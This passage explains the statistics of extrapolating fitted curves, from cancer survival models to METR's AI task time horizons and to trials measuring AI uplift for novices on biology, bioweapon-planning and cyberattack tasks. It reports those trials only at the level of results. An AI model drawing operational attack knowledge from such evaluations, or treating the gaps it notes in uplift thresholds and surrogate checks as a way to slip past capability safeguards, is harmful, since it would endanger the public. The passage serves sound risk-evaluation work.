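Here h*(t) is the death rate of people of the same age and sex in the general population, taken from published tables, and λ(t) is the excess due to the disease. The analyst fits the candidate curve only to the excess, which cannot be negative. Patients' predicted death rate therefore never falls below that of other people their age.

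In *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models*, Sweeting, Rutherford and colleagues (2023) extrapolated survival from a German study of 686 breast cancer patients with at most 7.3 years of follow-up. For patients with lower-grade tumours, seven ordinary curves gave estimates of mean survival over the next 30 years ranging from 7.5 years (Gompertz) to 14.3 years (exponential). Those two curves had AICs 23 and 39 above the best, so an analyst could have dropped both on fit alone. The estimates from the other five span a narrower range.

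Adding general population mortality reduced the spread only a little. It sets a floor under the death rate, which excludes curves that are too optimistic but not those that are too pessimistic. By year 20, the ordinary Gompertz curve has a death rate about 75 times the average rate estimated from the exponential. A doctor could rule out a rate that high, but a floor can't. For novices using an AI model, the success rate of trained specialists might similarly set a ceiling, as long as the model doesn't make novices better than specialists.

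The estimates moved much closer together when Sweeting and colleagues also assumed that some patients are cured and afterwards die at the same rate as other people. The range became 13.5 to 17.5 years, which barely overlaps with the original one, so the assumption also raised the estimates. The curves' agreement is not evidence for the cure assumption, because they all share it, and the data support it only weakly. Five of the curves put the cured share between 58% and 67%, while the best-fitting and worst-fitting curves both put it at zero. The cure models also seemed to underestimate the observed death rate in the sixth year.

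The trial sometimes limits such an assumption. Latimer and Adler describe NICE's appraisal of tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for blood cancer, in which the estimated share of cured patients varied by 35 percentage points between models. The company's preferred model estimated a share higher than the proportion of trial patients who were still event-free. The committee chose a model with a lower estimate.

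Other outside sources include disease registries, older trials and expert opinion. Jackson, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *Extrapolating Survival from Randomized Trials Using External Data*, caution that using outside data requires assumptions about how survival differs between the trial's patients and the outside population. *Structured expert elicitation to inform long-term survival extrapolations using alternative parametric distributions* argues for formal elicitation partly because experts can take such differences into account. If outside information contradicts every curve fitted to the trial, analysts can use the tool in Gallacher's *SurvInt* (2024), which finds curves that pass through survival figures they specify.

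If the uncertainty remains too large, NICE can recommend temporary funding through England's Cancer Drugs Fund while the trial continues, as it did for tisagenlecleucel. NICE then reappraises the drug using the longer follow-up data. Latimer and Adler note that NICE rarely reviews other drugs as thoroughly, so most extrapolations go unchecked.

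## AI time horizons: eleven ways to draw the success curve

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method, define a model's *50% time horizon* as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A horizon is a kind of crossing score read off a curve of success against task length. This curve falls instead of rising, and it is fitted to hundreds of tasks rather than three or five anchors.

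### From task results to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, used from January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest just under 30 hours. METR timed paid professionals on most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

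METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and the analyst estimates h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The estimates maximize the likelihood, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar ones. Solving the formula for t gives the task length at any other success rate:

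t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR measured in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

The curve has only two coefficients, so it can't fit its top and bottom separately. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that better performance on tasks near a model's 20% horizon can lower its 80% horizon. He would have preferred a spline constrained so that it never rises. But the suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra coefficients, and METR refits the curve about 300,000 times to calculate its intervals.

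### The edge of the task suite

With these values of h and β, the curve for Opus 4.6 predicts 98% success on a one-minute task and 37% on a 30-hour task. The suite has no longer tasks, so the data cover only the part of the curve above 37%. The symmetry of the logistic formula determines the rest, so the model's success on short tasks in effect sets its predicted failure rate on tasks longer than any in the suite.

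This gets worse as models get stronger. If a model passed every attempt, raising h would always raise the likelihood, and the fit would have no finite horizon. Opus 4.6 failed enough tasks to avoid this, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for the model's horizon as 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. Some resamples contain few of the long tasks that the model fails, so the refitted curve hardly falls, which is how the upper limit can be more than twice the length of the longest task.

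Since May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. The notice limits how far to trust the fitted curve, as does EFSA's check on benchmark doses far below the tested range. METR's limit is stricter because 16 hours is well within the range of task lengths.

### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

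Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success and refitted the curve. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The likelihood heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure adds log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood, where p is the predicted probability of success. That is −6.9 if the curve predicted 99.9% success, −3.9 if it predicted 98% and only −0.7 if it predicted 50%. One failure on a trivial task can therefore count ten times as much as one on a task at the model's horizon. The fit reduces this penalty by flattening the curve, which lowers the predicted success on easy tasks.

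A flatter curve also predicts more success on long tasks. The curves fitted to the real and altered results have β of about 0.6 and 0.9, and they cross at about five hours, where both predict roughly 62% success. Flattening the curve tilts it around that point, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon. Only Opus 4.6 had a large drop in its 50% horizon, probably because that horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Weaker models have plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point to constrain the estimate.

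An error in METR's own analysis worked the same way. Until March 3, 2026, the fit penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### The alternatives

METR tried eleven alternatives to its logistic curve to find out how much the form of the curve matters. Seven use a formula with a fixed shape, and the last four in the table do not.

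| Fit | How it differs from METR's logistic |
|---|---|
| Fixed slope | All AI models share one value of β. |
| Reliability ceiling | Predicted success never exceeds 99.5%, even on trivial tasks. |
| Beta-binomial with ceiling | Repeated attempts at a task may also tend to succeed or fail together. |
| Cauchy | The curve approaches 0 and 1 very slowly, so failures on easy tasks are less surprising. |
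| Weibull | Failure takes the place of death in a survival model, which amounts to a complementary log-log curve for failure. |
| Least-squares logistic | The fit minimizes squared errors, which limits the influence of any one surprising failure. |
| Least-squares Cauchy | The same, with the Cauchy curve. |
| Local linear (LOESS) | A separate line at each length, fitted to the nearest half of the data. |
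| Monotone spline | A flexible curve that can never rise. |
| Isotonic | A series of pieces that can never rise. |
| Rolling average | The average success rate on tasks within a factor of two in length. |

For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods give 50% horizons from roughly 8 to 12 hours, a factor of about 1.5, with METR's published figure near the top. Their 80% horizons differ by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and many raise the 80% horizons.

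METR compared the methods by cross-validation. It left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to a model's remaining results and scored the predictions for the missing family. The fixed-slope logistic had the lowest error on both measures, apparently because estimating a separate slope for every model adds more noise than information. LOESS, Weibull and most other logistic fits had similar scores. As in the five-anchor example, the scores measure accuracy only at task lengths the data already cover.

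The curves differ more beyond those lengths. METR published enough detail about four of them to calculate the horizon each gives for Opus 4.6 at three success rates. The last column shows METR's estimate after correcting for errors in the task lengths. The next part explains this correction.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | 20% horizon | 50% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 1 h 10 min | 12 h | 125 h | 7 h 38 min |
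| Reliability ceiling | 1 h 17 min | 11 h 10 min | 95 h | 7 h 4 min |
| Weibull | 1 h 8 min | 11 h 10 min | 60 h | 6 h 49 min |
| Fixed slope | 1 h 36 min | 8 h 20 min | 45 h | 7 h 51 min |

The 20% horizons differ by a factor of almost three, and all of them are longer than any task in the suite. They could matter more for safety than the 50% horizons, because a model that succeeds one time in five may be enough for someone who can attempt a dangerous task repeatedly.

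### Tasks or curves

Even so, METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Its interval for Opus 4.6 supports this, since the ends differ by a factor of 13 while the estimates from different curves differ by a factor of 1.5. This slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the interval also depends on the curve. There are no tasks near the interval's upper limit of 66 hours, so the logistic formula determines the result there.

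A cleaner test keeps the logistic curve and changes the tasks. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This 40% drop is larger than the effect of any alternative curve. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts, while its predecessor succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. For most other models, leaving out these tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%.

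A few tasks can have this much influence because long ones are scarce. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite, although the best models' horizons passed through that range during 2025. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The new horizons mostly stayed within the old intervals, but those were wide.

The kind of task can change the estimated horizon far more than the choice of curve does. Kwa's note for METR puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. OpenAI has measured its agents on its own researchers' work. By October 2026 they completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.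 That suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours at most, although METR had measured 12 hours for a model eight months older. These gaps reflect differences in the work each horizon is supposed to represent, not sampling error.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that look longest, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. To correct for this, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 under the usual logistic, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It also brought the four curves in the table much closer together, so much of the difference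 between them may come from how noisy lengths affect each one.

But this correction itself extrapolates along an assumed exponential curve. Adding as much noise as METR thinks the data already contain increased the horizon by between 0% and 150%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction lowers them.

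METR's judgement therefore holds up for the 50% horizon. It is much less secure for the 20% horizon, because no tasks exist at the relevant lengths, so the curve determines the estimate.

In August 2026, METR's results page still used a separate logistic for each model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, added new and harder tasks to the data. On those with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. Models did worse on the update's open-ended work. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

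### Where fit can improve the curve

The existing tasks still contained information that METR's logistic missed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted 26 AI models together and let the data determine how difficulty grows with task length:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Each AI model has its own ability α, but all models share β and the function f. METR's fixed-slope logistic is the special case in which f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline for f. In a second version, they also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts at one task to have the same result. Both versions did better than the fixed-slope logistic on all 12 cross-validated measures.

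The fitted f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI models. Outside that range, f is close to a straight line. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Like the scores discussed earlier, human time is an unevenly spaced scale.

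METR had tried splines without beating the fixed-slope logistic, probably because it fitted a separate one for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian used one shape for all models, which gave them enough data to see the flat stretch. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match the old one. Nguyen and Fithian warn that f may not stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. It could be flat or steep there, and a check on the existing tasks would not detect this.

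### What averaging would add

METR published the spread of results from its curves without weighting them, so its comparison is in effect an envelope. Likelihood-based weights such as Akaike's would not work for all the methods, because some minimize squared errors or average nearby results. Stacking could use the cross-validated predictions. Equal weights would favour the logistic shape, because five of the twelve curves (METR's own and four of the alternatives) are versions of it.

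The choice of weights would make only a modest difference to the 50% horizon. A plain average of the four curves in the table is 10 hours 40 minutes before correcting for noisy task lengths and about 7 hours 20 minutes after. Any weighted average of the four corrected curves falls between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so the correction changes the average more than reweighting the corrected curves could.

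Averaging over the curves would hardly widen the interval. Suppose every curve had an interval as wide as the logistic's 5 to 66 hours. On a logarithmic scale, that width corresponds to a within-curve variance of about 0.43. Curves whose estimates differ by at most a factor of 1.5 can add a between-curve variance of at most 0.04, even with half the weight on the lowest estimate and half on the highest. The combined interval would then be less than 5% wider. It could even be narrower, because a curve with a shared slope has fewer coefficients to estimate and may well have a smaller interval.

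Averaging would mainly improve the central estimate. Most of the alternatives give a lower 50% horizon than METR's logistic, for reasons covered in the analysis of short-task failures. An average would reduce this bias, but so would switching to the fixed-slope logistic, which also predicted the held-out tasks better.

At the 20% horizon, the average would depend heavily on which curves the analyst includes. The plain average of the four is about 80 hours, and leaving out METR's logistic lowers it to about 67. Results on tasks of 50 or 100 hours would improve the estimate far more than a better weighting method.

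### The same difficulty in forecasting growth

METR also fits a trend to models' horizons by release date, which again requires choosing a curve. In February 2026, an independent analyst refitted METR's data with a Bayesian model and four growth paths: METR's exponential, two that grew faster, and one that levelled off. The four paths' estimated scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about 6 points on a logarithmic scale, and their average squared errors were the same to three decimal places. But the 50% horizon almost never reaches one month on the path that levels off, while it eventually passes one month on the other three.

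Turning those scores into weights would be risky. If an analyst used them in place of log-likelihoods, a gap of 6 points would give the best path about 400 times the weight of the worst. Adding data on older models shrank the largest gap to about 3 points, which would reduce that ratio to about 20.

Kwa's note for METR describes a forecasting model in which changing only the assumption about how much faster than exponentially horizons will grow can shift the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

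Later data count against one proposal. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They put its midpoint, after which growth slows, at June 6, 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, and GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been below about five hours. METR added Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon, eleven days after the preprint's date. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

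Ge and colleagues offered the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and accepted that the data alone could not rule out exponential growth. The newer horizons rule out their ceiling, but an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would still look exponential so far.

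## Biology trials as anchors for dangerous capability

METR fits its curves to hundreds of tasks, but biology has only about a dozen trials that compare people with and without access to AI models. A mid-2026 literature search found eleven, and at least one more has come out since. Fitting a curve from benchmark score to real-world uplift requires some of these trials to be comparable enough to plot together.

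### What the trials found

The largest trial of hands-on laboratory work ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is consistent with AI lowering the completion rate by up to about 10 percentage points or raising it by up to about 7.

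The AI group did do better on intermediate steps, leading at 21 of the 22 that Hong and colleagues tracked. They estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. After the trial, they also designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and it gave an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A large benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is plausible.

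The uplift was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert results. The two studies provided models of about the same generation, so similar proxy scores corresponded to uplift by a factor of about 4 on one outcome and about 1.4 on the other. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) interprets this as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

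Anthropic has run smaller trials with a separate result for each model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists their results as uplift ratios, the average score with AI divided by the average score without it. In a 2025 trial, novices drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The ratio was 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4, and only the Opus 4 result was statistically significant. In another trial that year, biologists with PhDs did a written task about reconstructing a virus. The ratios were 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

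*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest trial, which comes from Amazon. Non-experts were asked to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some participants used the model from the start, while others first planned without it and then used it to revise. Gupta and colleagues treat these as two kinds of uplift. They confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks.

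### Which trials can share a plot

Two trials can go on the same plot if they measure the same outcome in the same kind of people and each result belongs to one model with a known proxy score. The table adds four more trials: one by the US research institute RAND, one by OpenAI, a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory and one that Anthropic ran in 2026.

| Trial | Outcome | Participants | AI on offer | Uplift ratio |
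|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Viability of attack plans | 15 teams of mixed expertise | Two models | 0.94 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research tasks | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | 1.15 |
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | A hands-on laboratory task | 10 novices | OpenAI's o1 | Not significant |
| Anthropic plans, 2025 | Score for a written plan | Novices | One model for each ratio | 1.5, 1.7, 2.5 |
| Anthropic virology, 2025 | Score for a written task | Biologists with PhDs | One model for each ratio | 1.32, 1.82, 1.97 |
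| Wet-lab trial, 2025 | Completing the core hands-on tasks | 153 novices | Free choice among three companies' models | 0.79 |
| Computer-based study, 2026 | Accuracy on eight task sets | 57 novices | Free choice among many models | 4.16 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Score for a written plan | 33 biologists with PhDs | Several models | 1.7 |
| Amazon, 2026 | Expert grades for attack plans | Non-experts with some training | A pre-release model | No confirmed uplift in biology |

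Only two rows have more than one usable point, and each has three. Both come from the same developer, but they measure different outcomes with different participants. Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 appear in both, so we can compare the rows directly. Between those two models, the ratio rises by 1.0 for the novices' plans and by 0.5 for the biologists' written task. The gap between the models on any benchmark is the same in both rows, so the curve for the novices' plans must be twice as steep as the curve for the biologists' task.

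Hands-on success is the measure closest to the outcome of concern, but no two results for it can be plotted together, because the wet-lab trial and the Los Alamos pilot used different tasks and only the pilot tested a single model. The mid-2026 search found no laboratory trial with experts.

The studies even define "novice" differently. About half of Hong and colleagues' participants came from biological sciences. Zhang and colleagues used ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for the written tasks, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience for the other tasks. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant life science for their biology scenarios. These differences could shift the curve, because people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*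 notes that people with this background can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends the uplift ratio because it has no units and can therefore be compared across tasks. But the highest possible ratio depends on how well people do without AI. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, the control group scored 0.37 out of 1, so even a perfect score with AI would give a ratio of only 2.7. In the wet-lab trial, the control group's success rate was 6.6%, so the ratio could reach 15. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and only the wet-lab trial could have shown an uplift that large.

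### Fitting a curve to two or three points

Novices' plans showed a 1.7-fold uplift with Sonnet 4 and a 2.5-fold uplift with Opus 4. If the two models scored 50 and 60 on some benchmark (these scores are invented), any curve with two adjustable coefficients that can rise from 1.7 to 2.5 could be fitted exactly to both points. Here are three such curves, with a fivefold uplift as the decision threshold. The ceiling of 4 is the highest possible ratio if the control group scores 25%.

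| Curve | Uplift at 50 | Uplift at 60 | Uplift at 80 | Crossing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 91 |
| Exponential | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 78 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 4 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | Never |

In the five-anchor example the curves nearly tied. Here they tie exactly, whatever the two results are, because each curve has as many coefficients as there are points. The information-criterion weights are therefore one third each and don't help choose between the curves. The plain average at 80 is about 4.4, below the threshold. Leaving out the curve with a ceiling raises the average to about 4.8, and using only the exponential gives 5.4.

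Adding Sonnet 3.7 as a third point leaves one spare point to check the curve against, but its uplift ratio is too uncertain. The ratio was 1.5 in the trial with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but 2.1 in an earlier Anthropic trial on the same kind of task, reported with the release of Sonnet 3.7. The trials may have differed in their details, but the difference of 0.6 is nearly as large as the 0.8 between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. If we use 2.1, uplift falls from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then rises for Opus 4, a pattern that none of the three curves can fit.

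The trials were also small. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier uplift studies with only 8 to 10 participants. In groups this small, one or two unusually able people can change a ratio enough to reverse the ranking of the curves.

### Why the novices failed

Knowing why novices fail could help decide between link functions where goodness of fit can't. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the wet-lab trial. One task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. Sixty people in the AI group reached this step, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as passing it. But many had asked for several options, only some of which were right. On their last attempts, only 29 people were following a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

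The hands-on part of the task may therefore have been easier than it looked, with a success rate of up to 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, about twice as many as actually did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

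Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial may be weak evidence about current models. It also gives some reason to expect that success on this task will rise quickly as planning errors disappear and then level off where manual skill becomes the obstacle, which would favour a curve with a ceiling. However, better models might also help people with the manual work, for example by diagnosing failures from photographs, and we can't estimate from the trial how high the ceiling would then be.

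### When participants choose among several models

In both large novice studies, participants could switch between models whenever they liked. Zhang and colleagues wanted this because a real attacker could check one model's answers against another's. But it means the trial's result can't be plotted against any one model's proxy score.

One option is to plot a trial's result at the score of the best model available. Zhang and colleagues added Opus 4 halfway through their study, and only 11% of participants used it. Using Opus 4's score would therefore attribute to it a result that came mostly from other models. If Opus 4 is the stronger model, the point would be too far to the right. The fitted curve would then predict too little uplift for a given score, and its crossing score would be too high.

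Another option is to average the models' scores, weighted by how much people used each one. That is closer to what happened, but it treats an hour spent comparing two models' answers as equivalent to half an hour with each. An analyst also cannot safely compare participants in the same trial who preferred different models, because the trial did not assign models at random, and people who find the best model quickly may be more capable in other ways.

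Even random errors in the proxy scores flatten the fitted slope. If the anchors' true scores have variance v and the assigned scores add independent errors with variance e, a straight line fitted to many anchors will have, on average, v/(v + e) of the true slope. For example, if the standard deviation is 10 points for the true scores and 5 points for the errors, the fitted slope will average 80% of the true one. A line that is too flat predicts too little uplift for a model above the observed range.

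The outcome also depends on how well people use the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. One of the wet-lab trial's co-authors, writing for METR, points out that such trials measure a model's capability and its users' skill together. In that trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, though images might have helped with troubleshooting. As people learn to use AI better, the same model could provide more uplift at the same proxy score, so an old anchor can become too low.

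### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials are too slow to keep up with new models. Four frontier models came out while the wet-lab trial was running. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes to fill the gaps with a regression trained on past trials:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a coefficient the analyst estimates from models with both benchmark scores and a trial result. The trained formula, called a surrogate, would predict the uplift of a new minor version from its benchmark scores alone. Developers would still run human trials as spot checks and whenever the predicted uplift passed a fixed threshold. For biology, the proposed benchmarks are a blend of instruction-following tests and graduate-level biology exams.

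There are too few trials so far to estimate such a formula. It has three coefficients, one for each of the two benchmarks and a constant term, and the longest series in the table has only three points. The regression would therefore fit almost any pair of benchmarks perfectly, including two that have nothing to do with biology. Holding out one model to test the prediction would leave two points, which infinitely many formulas would fit. Pooling the two Anthropic series gives six points, but their slopes differ by a factor of two, so each series needs its own three coefficients, again as many coefficients as points.

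The choice of curve would still matter with more data, because the proposed formula is a straight line. In the two-point example, the line predicts an uplift of 4.1 for a model that scores 80. This is below the fivefold threshold, so the developer would not run a trial. The exponential curve fits just as well and predicts 5.4, which would call for one. A surrogate with the wrong shape could therefore lead the developer to skip the trial that would have exposed the error.

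The proposal limits this risk by using the surrogate only for minor versions, whose scores should be close to those of models already tested. This limit is sensible as long as developers measure each version's distance from the last model tested in a trial. If they measure from the last release instead, a series of small steps can take them far beyond the trial data.

Benchmarks can also stop being informative. The co-author writing for METR says that AI models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. Once scores are close to the maximum, a model can become much more useful in a laboratory with little change in its score. The co-author proposes large trials about twice a year to check what the benchmarks still predict. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that went to fixed costs, and testing another model with participants already recruited would be straightforward.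 Such trials could eventually provide enough data points for a surrogate.

### Asking experts to draw the curve

Experts can supply data points where trials have not. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* describes a two-hour online cybersecurity workshop in which experts considered a criminal group that had already gained access to a large company and was trying to create and deploy malware. The organisers told them the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters.

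The experts then looked at five tasks from the Cybench benchmark in order of difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise it. The organisers drew a curve through the results by Bayesian interpolation, which gives less weight to points where the experts disagree.

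Five experts gave estimates for all five tasks. Their average final estimates were as follows.

| Fastest human time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 min | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 h 3 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 h 4 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 h 30 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

For the hardest task, everyone in group A estimated 70% or 75%, and both people in group B estimated 38%. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought competition puzzles are isolated problems and are weak evidence about the messier work of a real attack. After discussion, the five experts effectively gave two opinions, so treating their estimates as five independent observations would make the average look more precise than it is.

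The groups drew different curves, and averaging them produces a third that nobody had argued for. Suppose the decision threshold is a 50% chance of success. If we interpolate between the tasks, group A's curve crosses the threshold at a task length of about 3 hours 10 minutes, and the average of all five experts' curves crosses it at about 4 hours 20 minutes. Group B's curve doesn't reach it within the range of tasks. If we extend the last part of that curve in a straight line, it crosses at about 9 hours on a scale of minutes and about 11 hours on a scale of log minutes. Unlike the average, an envelope of the curves would show this disagreement.

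Presenting the tasks in order of difficulty may also have influenced the slope, because it made some participants feel inclined to raise their estimate each time. The slight fall in group A's average at the third task suggests that they didn't do so automatically, but a random order would have been a better safeguard.

In their December 2025 method, Murray and colleagues give the experts more time and ask for more detail. Working separately, the experts give a best guess for each quantity, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss their answers and revise them. A model counts as able to solve a task only if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. A full scenario can contain tens of quantities and take experts up to a month of part-time work. One complete cyber scenario cost about $10,000, far less than a wet-lab trial.

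Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers by secretly falsifying 3 of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is a good sign, but those probabilities concerned attacks without AI, where experts have records and experience to draw on, and nobody has comparable experience of models that don't exist yet.

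To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists and averaged its answers. These estimates rose with task difficulty and closely matched those of one of the two workshop groups. But the groups differed by a factor of almost two on the hardest task, so matching one of them doesn't show that the estimates are right. In another check, estimates based on two similar benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, which shows that they are consistent but not that they are accurate.

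All of this uses expert judgement in place of trial results. The fitted interval narrows when several experts agree, just as it would if several trials agreed. But agreement among trials is evidence about novices, whereas experts may agree simply because they have read the same papers.

According to the co-author writing for METR, the wet-lab trial's result surprised most domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting), and several lowered their estimates of current risk. A curve these experts drew beforehand would probably have been too high at the point the trial measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk fell in a much narrower range once respondents had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. It is hard to know how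 much of the narrowing came from the trial's results, since people tend to move towards their peers' answers anyway.

The same forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This gives one point on a second curve, which relates uplift to harm. Even with perfect laboratory trials, researchers would have to estimate this curve by judgement, because no ethical experiment can measure how often people who gain the skill would go on to cause an outbreak.

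## Reporting a threshold when the curve is unknown

A developer can't wait for a dozen comparable trials before deciding what to do with a new model. It has to act on the existing anchors, so someone has to report what they imply. The five invented anchors from earlier have 40 novices each and success rates that rise from 5% to 20%. A new model scores 80, and the developer wants to know whether the model is over the 40% threshold.

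### Three reports from the same five fits

The fullest report lists every candidate curve.

| Curve | Weight | Success rate at 80 (95% interval) | Crossing score | Lower end of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
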